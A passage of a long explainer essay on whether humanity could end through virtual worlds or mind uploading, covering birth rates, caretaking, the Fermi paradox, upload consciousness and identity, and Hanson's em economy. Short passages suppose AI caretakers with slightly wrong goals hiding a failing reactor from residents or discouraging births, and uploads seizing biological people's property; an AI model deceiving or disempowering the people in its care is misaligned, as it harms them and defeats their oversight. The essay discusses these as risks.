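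Even if they are right, teenage births are a poor guide to whether a population will die out. Many teenage pregnancies are unplanned, and a woman who avoids one at 17 may have two children in her thirties. In the typical country in their study, births to women aged 25 and over showed no comparable break in trend.

The evidence on sex doesn't fit Miller's argument neatly either. In national surveys that Myers and Hooper cite, the share of 15–19-year-olds who had recently had sex hardly changed between 2002 and 2017–2019, but the share using contraception rose from 84% to 94%. Among women aged 25–29, the share who had recently had sex fell from 75% to 61%, which looks more like entertainment replacing relationships. But their estimated effect on births was smallest for that age group, at 1.0–1.3%.

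Economists have also built models in which better entertainment lowers birth rates. In *Wide and Shallow*, people use phones to keep up many shallow friendships and put less time into the close relationships that lead to children. Holding phone prices at their 2007 level in the model removes 43% of the decline in the American birth rate. *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* (2026) similarly argues that better leisure technology makes staying single more attractive in Japan. These models show that the effect could be large if people behave as the economists assume.

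Smartphones probably reduced births among young women, but nobody has measured the effect reliably. An 8% reduction is also much smaller than the halving in the population model. The record of attempts to reverse low birth rates is more worrying. South Korea has spent roughly $270 billion since 2006 to encourage births, according to Myers and Hooper, but its fertility rate is still far below its 2006 level, despite a small rise since 2023. A government that wanted people to leave a virtual world and raise children would have centuries to try, but it might need something much more effective than money.

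### Who would look after everyone?

Part-time users could get up to cook, work and exercise, but people who stayed inside permanently would need others to do their work and to feed, wash and turn them day and night. Even if one full-time carer could look after ten people, which is optimistic, the 7.92 billion people in the virtual worlds would need 792 million carers, ten times the number of resisters in the model.

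Without robots, the residents would have to take turns working outside. If each carer looked after ten people inside, each person would spend one year in eleven outside, and more once farmers, electricians and doctors were included. Such a society could last, and its members would still spend most of their lives in virtual worlds. But each generation would be half the size of the last, so there would be fewer and fewer young people to look after the old.

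Robots could fill the gap, but they and the computers would still need energy, spare parts and somewhere to put the waste. In Scientific American's *Social Distancing on a Cosmic Scale*, the astronomer Avi Loeb imagines a civilisation that retreats into a sealed technological habitat and loses interest in everything outside. Even that civilisation would draw power from a star or a reactor and produce waste, because the laws of thermodynamics require it.

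A breakdown would be far more dangerous for people who couldn't get up. If the power fails for a week today, most people can walk to a neighbour's house or a well. Someone whose muscles have wasted away after ten years in a tank might die of thirst beside a full water bottle. Separate centres with their own power would help, since a fire in one wouldn't affect the rest. But if every centre ran the same software, one bad update could stop them all on the same day. That would be an enormous disaster, but humanity wouldn't go extinct because the resisters would survive.

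People inside might also stop paying attention to physical threats. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, which showed that people might be able to deflect a dangerous one if they saw it early enough. Somebody has to keep looking. Suppose that a neglectful civilisation has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed in any century. Its chance of lasting 100,000 years is:

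0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

The risk would be easy to ignore in any one lifetime. Unlike a software failure, a disaster of this kind could also kill the resisters.

The obvious solution is to have AI care for people's bodies and protect them from asteroids, which could work very well. AI might be able to watch the sky indefinitely without lapses in attention. If people wanted children but didn't want to interrupt their virtual lives, machines might one day handle pregnancy and much of the childcare. The population could then stay level for as long as the machines kept working.

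Living in virtual worlds maintained by AI caretakers would be an extreme form of gradual disempowerment. The caretakers would control the residents' food and air as well as everything they saw, so residents could not independently check conditions outside. A caretaker with a slightly wrong goal, such as keeping residents calm, might not tell them about a failing reactor. One told to use as few resources as possible might discourage births.

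AI caretakers could also make Miller's prediction about who inherits the earth wrong. In Miller's account, the resisters take over because everyone else leaves the land and dies out. If machines were still farming, mining and guarding that land for people in virtual worlds, 80 million resisters might have no room to expand. Their survival would then depend on whether the machines let them live there.

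### Has this already happened to aliens?

Miller's essay was an answer to the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where all the aliens were. The Galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. Ivliev (2026) notes in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a probe moving at 1% of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy in about ten million years, a thousandth of its age. Yet nobody has found an alien probe or signal.

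Miller suggests that the aliens got addicted to computer games and mostly died out. The futurist John Smart gave a more optimistic version in 2012, the transcension hypothesis, in which advanced civilisations turn inward and build ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers until they have little interest in the rest of the universe. Smart's aliens thrive where we can't see them, as do Loeb's in their sealed habitats. If any of these accounts is right, the absence of any sign of aliens might indicate what will happen to us.

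All of them have trouble with exceptions, because it takes only one expanding civilisation to fill the Galaxy with probes. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations have arisen and each had a 99% chance of turning inward. The chance that all of them did so is:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004%

Each civilisation would need a 99.93% chance of retreating into virtual worlds for the Galaxy to have even odds of being silent. With only ten civilisations, a 99% chance each would give a 90% chance of silence, but then the silence would hardly be a puzzle. The same objection applies within a species. Miller expects some families to resist the temptation and take over their planet, and he imagines their descendants eventually meeting like-minded aliens, but those aliens have already had billions of years to get here.

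Smart replies in effect that there are no exceptions, because dense computing is more efficient wherever you build it. That may give every civilisation a good reason to build dense computers, but not to build only those. Ivliev argues that a civilisation could do nearly all its computing at home and still send out small probes carrying archives and genetic material, in case of a disaster on its own planet. Accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to 1% of light speed would take at least 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large nuclear power station generates in about half a day. Slowing it down again would take additional energy. A society that lived entirely in virtual worlds would have an especially good reason to make a backup, since everything it valued would depend on a few machines.

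Loeb answers that such a society would avoid space because it is dangerous and can't be controlled. That would keep people at home, but they could send machines without risking themselves.

A galaxy would give off an unusual amount of waste heat if a civilisation were using most of its starlight. Astronomers have looked for such galaxies and have found no clear case. This is evidence against civilisations on that scale, but the searches could easily have missed a smaller one, such as a few planets full of contented virtual residents.

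The absence of aliens may also have nothing to do with virtual worlds. Life may rarely begin, or may rarely produce intelligence. Ivliev cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who found that scientists know so little about these steps that we could quite plausibly be alone in the observable universe. If we are, there were never any aliens to move into virtual worlds, so we can't learn from their absence what such worlds would do to us.

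## If everyone were uploaded, would humanity have survived?

A population living in virtual worlds could take centuries to die out. Uploading everyone with scans that destroyed the brain could end *Homo sapiens* much faster, even if it produced eight billion working uploads.

Whether uploading everyone would be a catastrophe depends on whether an upload is conscious, whether it is the same person as the original, and whether a world of uploads counts as humanity continuing. An upload could be conscious but still be a new person who only remembers the original's childhood. Humanity could continue through these new people, as it already does through children. But if uploads feel nothing, it hardly matters whether they have the original people's memories.

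The arguments below assume a perfect copy, since a crude one would raise doubts of its own.

### Would an upload be conscious?

You are conscious if there is something it is like to be you, such as how coffee tastes or how a burn feels. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two kinds of theory about which systems can be conscious. Functionalists think it depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a computer with the right organisation would be conscious. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious.

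Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either, and he sees no difference between the two that would explain why only neurons could.

In his main argument, he imagines surgeons replacing all your neurons, one at a time, with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. You behave normally throughout, because each chip sends the same signals as the original neuron. Your consciousness must either vanish at some point, fade gradually or stay.

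If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would make the difference between a full mental life and none, which is very hard to believe. If it faded, you might see only in black and white while sincerely saying that the sunset was red. You would be thinking clearly but completely wrong about your own experience. Chalmers finds that implausible too, so he concludes that consciousness would remain.

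In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) gives a reply that a biological theorist could use. People with Alzheimer's disease often discover what they have lost when they fail at something they used to do easily. Someone with perfect chips would never fail, so nothing would alert him to the loss. He would go on describing red sunsets because the chips would produce the same words whether or not he saw red.

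This reply is consistent, but if a man with half his brain replaced can be that wrong about what he sees, it becomes harder to explain how the rest of us know what we see.

Agar bases the biological side on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagines sitting in a room, using a huge rule book to choose which Chinese characters to send out in response to the ones that come in. His answers convince people outside that he understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word of it. Searle thinks computers are in the same position, and that a simulated mind doesn't really think, just as a simulated volcano doesn't really erupt. Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but points out that a simulated computer really does compute. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing.

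The hardware could also matter for reasons unrelated to being alive. According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system constrain one another. Its supporters think an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, even while running a perfect simulation of a brain, but a chip with brain-like wiring might have a good deal. If they are right, the same upload could be conscious on one machine and not on another, even though it would say the same things on both.

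### Would it be you?

Suppose the upload is conscious. Chalmers asks what would happen if technicians scanned a man called Dave without harming him. Two people would then remember being Dave: BioDave, who has the original body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. Most of us would say BioDave is still Dave and should keep his house. But if DigiDave is only a copy in that case, it is hard to see how destroying Dave's brain could turn the copy into Dave.

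One answer is that you survive as whoever continues you most closely. DigiDave, the upload, would then be Dave only if BioDave, the biological original, didn't exist. Oddly, whether you had lived through the scan could then depend on whether a technician in another room had remembered to destroy your old brain.

Gradual uploading seems safer. Suppose devices replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It seems wrong to say that any one month's replacement killed him, and if none did, he is still there at the end. Chalmers then imagines shortening the process to hours, minutes and finally an instant, at which point it looks like an ordinary destructive upload.

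That kind of reasoning can go wrong. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but eventually there is no heap. Survival might likewise come in degrees, with a little less of Dave left each month. The stages in between could also matter, since a ship whose planks are replaced one at a time is still the same ship, while an identical one built from scratch is a new ship. Chalmers is fairly confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but he would hesitate to have a destructive scan.

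The method he trusts most is the hardest to carry out. To replace 86 billion neurons in 100 months, the devices would have to copy and replace about 330 a second inside a living brain.

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, thought that people worry too much about identity. If surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body and both halves worked, the two people who woke up couldn't both be you, because they would be different people. But if only one half had worked, you would probably have called it survival, and it hardly seems as bad as death if the other half works too. As Chalmers explains, Parfit concluded that what matters is a special relation to a future person, which you could have to both of the people who wake up. You could say the same about BioDave and DigiDave.

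I doubt this would comfort BioDave much if he learned he was about to die. It also doesn't settle which of them would own the house. But it gives people a reason to care about their uploads even if they don't expect to wake up as them.

Another philosopher, Susan Schneider, is much more pessimistic. Nautilus quotes her saying that an upload wouldn't be conscious and wouldn't be you, and that uploading would in effect be "not a route to digital immortality but suicide". In Horgan's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she is less certain about consciousness, saying that microchips may or may not be able to support it and that she expects people to find out eventually.

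Schneider also worries about gradual change. Futurism reports that she warned that if you keep adding chips to your brain, at some point you will end your life. This is a better argument against enhancements that change how you think than against exact replacements, which are designed to change nothing.

Philosophers as a group are closer to Schneider's view. In a 2020 poll, 54% of about 1,000 philosophers said that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 27% said survival. They split almost evenly on a teleporter that destroys your body and builds an identical one from new matter, with 40% saying death and 35% survival. The teleported person would have an ordinary living brain, so part of the difference probably comes from doubts about whether computers can be conscious.

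### Is uploading worth the risk?

Agar argues that you can decide whether to upload without settling any of this. He treats the choice as a bet on whether Searle is right or Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, who expects people to upload and become vastly more intelligent. Uploading gives you a longer life and a better mind if Kurzweil is right, but if Searle is right, it kills you and puts a machine that feels nothing in your place.

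Agar supposes that you are 80% sure of Kurzweil's view. He doesn't put values on the outcomes, so the ones here are invented. Let a long, healthy life in your own brain be worth 100, and a successful upload 120:

| Choice | Kurzweil is right (80%) | Searle is right (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep your brain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Upload and destroy it | 120 | 0 | 96 |

Uploading would probably work, but keeping your brain is still the better choice. With these values, uploading is a bad bet whenever the chance of death is above about 17%.

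But the answer depends heavily on the figure of 120. If medicine offered 1,000 years, uploading offered 10,000, and you valued every year equally, uploading would give 8,000 years on average and be much better. Agar's argument works only if the extra benefits are worth fairly little. He compares them with lottery prizes. Most people would rather have a one in ten chance of $1 million than a one in a thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million buys most of what they want.

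He also thinks a successful upload could be worse than staying biological. You might become so different that you no longer cared about your children. If so, uploading would be a bad choice even with no risk of death.

The bet assumes that ordinary medicine can offer a very long life. Agar borrows the idea from the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who hopes that new treatments will one day add years to people's lives faster than those years pass. Medicine is nowhere near that point. Agar only needs it to get there before uploading becomes available, which seems plausible but far from certain.

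He accepts that the calculation changes for someone who is dying. If your last six months in your own brain are worth 1 and a successful upload is still worth 120, uploading is the better bet if it has more than a 0.8% chance of saving you. You could also enjoy those months first and have technicians scan your brain after death, giving up almost nothing.

A dying person may have other options, though. Taveira (2025), in *From Carbon to Silicon*, imagines a car-crash victim who must choose between an upload and a dangerous brain transplant into a new body. If the transplant had a 30% chance of success, the upload would need more than a 30% chance of being both conscious and the same person to be the better choice, assuming the two lives would be equally good.

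In his bet, Agar also treats death as the worst possible result. An upload that belonged to somebody else could have a life worse than death, so a dying person would need to know who would control the computer.

### What if everyone made the same mistake?

The first people to upload would probably be dying. Their uploads would tell their families that they felt wonderful, and some relatives would join them. After a few decades uploading might seem normal, and after a few centuries the last biological person might upload or die. The computers would keep running, and the uploads would hold weddings, give concerts and write novels about grief. But if the theorists who think consciousness requires biology were right, none of the uploads would feel anything.

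A world full of activity but without anyone whose existence matters could come about without a war, a hostile AI or anyone lying. *Ems Evolve* (2017), a blog post by someone who doesn't fear this outcome, uses Bostrom's term "Disneyland without children" for such a world.

Consciousness could also disappear later. Even if the first uploads were conscious, competition could gradually replace them with unconscious minds that did the same work more cheaply. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, describes this possibility. *Ems Evolve* treats it as a danger in a world where no single authority is powerful enough to prevent it. Even such an authority would need a way to tell which minds were conscious.

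Chalmers points out that there is no "consciousness meter". You could ask the uploads, but a perfect copy of someone who says she is conscious will say so too, whether or not it is true. Suppose that you are 80% sure uploads are conscious, and that they would report being happy and awake in either case. After hearing such a report, the probability that they are conscious is:

(0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 80%

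An upload's report that it is conscious is no evidence that it is, and a million more reports wouldn't help. The upload couldn't find out by checking for itself either. Agar notes that it would perform the machine equivalent of introspection and sincerely conclude that it was conscious, whether or not it was.

Schneider has proposed two tests for artificial consciousness. In one, researchers keep an AI from learning what humans say about consciousness, then see whether it can understand ideas such as a mind leaving its body. That wouldn't work on an upload, which would already have a lifetime of human memories. In the other, researchers replace part of a person's brain with a chip and ask the person whether some experience has gone. But if the chip copies the original tissue perfectly, the person will give the same answer as before, and if the answer changes, the chip may just be a bad copy.

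Chalmers expects people to stop worrying that uploads are unconscious once their friends and relatives have had partial uploads and seem normal. He thinks calling them unconscious will come to seem like calling people of another ethnic group unconscious. He is probably right about what people will believe, but their confidence wouldn't be evidence, because we would expect the same confidence if uploads were unconscious and everyone was about to upload by mistake.

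Unlike other risky procedures, mass uploading could fail for everyone at once. If an operation kills 1% of patients, 99% survive, but if there is a 20% chance that uploads can't be conscious, there is a 20% chance that no upload is conscious. The two kinds of risk look alike to one person, but only the second threatens the whole species. A simple precaution would be for some people to keep their brains. If 80 million did, a mistake would still kill more than 7.9 billion, but it wouldn't end human experience.

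### What would cheap copies do to the economy?

Even if every upload were conscious, people might not choose the world the uploads lived in. The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed account of such a world in *The Age of Em* (2016). He calls uploads "ems", short for emulations, and asks what would happen once companies could copy them like any other software.

Suppose an accountant earns $60,000 a year and an upload costs $2,000 a year to run. A firm scans one excellent accountant and makes 1,000 copies. Another firm does the same and charges slightly less. Since both can keep making copies, they can keep cutting prices until an accountant's pay is close to $2,000, which is enough to run an upload but too little for a biological accountant to live on.

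Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of the hardware, or $8,000 in this example. Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that growing populations push pay down to subsistence. An Econlib reviewer of Hanson's book calls Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological people, but thinks it would finally apply to minds that anyone could copy.

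In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), Hanson says that most uploads would be copies of the best few hundred humans and would typically run 1,000 times as fast as a biological brain. Many would exist for only a few hours, do one task, and then end or retire. Hanson thinks they would see ending as forgetting part of a day rather than dying. He expects them to work very long hours but to live in beautiful virtual surroundings, without hunger or disease.

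Biological people would lose their jobs and live on their investments, like pensioners. They could still become rich. Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks. If it doubled every month for a year, it would grow about 4,100-fold. Even if biological people's share of it fell from 100% to 1%, they would still own about 41 times as much as before.

That is an average, and as with other automation, people who owned nothing would miss out. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* makes this point about the slogan "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", in which Simon stands for plenty. Klein reports that Hanson advises making sure everyone has assets or insurance beforehand.

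### Is Hanson too optimistic?

Hanson assumes that uploads arrive while other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability. This now looks like the weakest part of his scenario, because language models already do some of the work of AI research and nobody has fully emulated a worm. If ordinary AI reaches human ability first, it could do the accountant's job without anyone copying a brain, and uploads would have little economic value.

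Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, argues in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that planning rules, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would prevent an economy from doubling every month, as Hanson forecasts. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that one could have said the same before farming or industry sped up growth, and that people eventually overcame those obstacles. Past jumps in growth are some evidence that it can jump again, but not that it can reach a particular speed.

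Small differences in wages would also matter a great deal to the uploads. A review also titled *The Age of Em* (2016) raises the question of whether pay would be 1% or 50% above subsistence. In the example above, an upload would have $20 a year to spare at 1% and $1,000 at 50%.

Caplan doubts that employers would pay uploads at all. He argues in a post on Econlib (2016) that whoever made the copies would choose which brains to copy and what circumstances they woke up in. An employer could pick docile people, threaten a few dozen copies with death to see how hard they could work, and hold the rest to that standard. Hanson answers that pain is a poor way to motivate creative work, and that the most productive people alive today don't work under threat of torture. That might protect an upload who designs software, but I find it less reassuring for one who does routine work or whose owner is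 cruel.

Caplan's other worry is that uploads would take biological people's property. Hanson hopes that they would leave it alone because they would rely on the same laws and banks. Caplan supposes that each generation of uploads has a 0.5% chance of seizing everything. Because uploads think so fast, he estimates the risk at about 40% in a single calendar year. That implies roughly 100 generations:

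1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

At 1,000 times human speed, these generations would last ten years each. With 30-year generations, there would be about 33 in a calendar year, and the risk would be 15%. Both figures are alarming, but they depend on Caplan's invented 0.5%. He also thinks docile uploads would pose no serious threat, so his fears about slavery and revolt partly offset each other.

Hanson says he offered only a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. He expects the age of uploads to last just a year or two of calendar time, and says little about what would happen to biological people afterwards. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* is more pessimistic. It predicts that clever uploads would find a way to take biological people's income, and that biological people would then go extinct unless the uploads chose to support them. It adds that if most uploads lived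 in a few huge cities, as Hanson predicts, a few large bombs could kill nearly all of them.

### When would it count as survival?

Some people think that a voluntary move from brains to computers wouldn't be extinction in any sense that matters. Everyone alive today will die, but we don't usually think of that as the end of humanity, because other people will carry on. If uploads remember our lives, love our children and keep playing our music, they might be better successors than descendants who have forgotten us.

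Hanson and Caplan disagree about this more than about economics. Hanson describes uploads as our descendants, and asks readers to try to see the world as uploads would before disowning them. Caplan says his descendants are the biological humans. Calling uploads our descendants doesn't prove that they are, but their not being biological seems a poor reason to deny it. We would probably accept a conscious upload of our grandmother more readily than a biological human from 300,000 years ago.

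This view requires uploads to be conscious, because otherwise there would be records of humanity but nobody to continue it. The uploads wouldn't necessarily have to be the same people as the originals. If every upload were a new person, eight billion people would have died, but humanity's future could still be as good as if their children had continued it.

People would also have to choose freely, rather than upload because wages had fallen below the price of food. Even eight billion free choices might not amount to a decision to end biological humanity, since each person could have assumed that many others would stay behind.

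For humanity to survive, the uploads would also have to keep recognisably human values. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, predicted that fast, cheap copying would let evolution reshape human values, because minds willing to copy themselves and accept hard or short lives would soon outnumber the rest. If nearly all the uploads eventually came from a few hundred people, most families would have no part in the future, even if everyone had been uploaded at first.

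Anyone who stayed biological would also need protection. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* warns that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. For example, if every upload had one vote, someone could make a billion copies of himself the night before an election and outvote every biological person in Europe.
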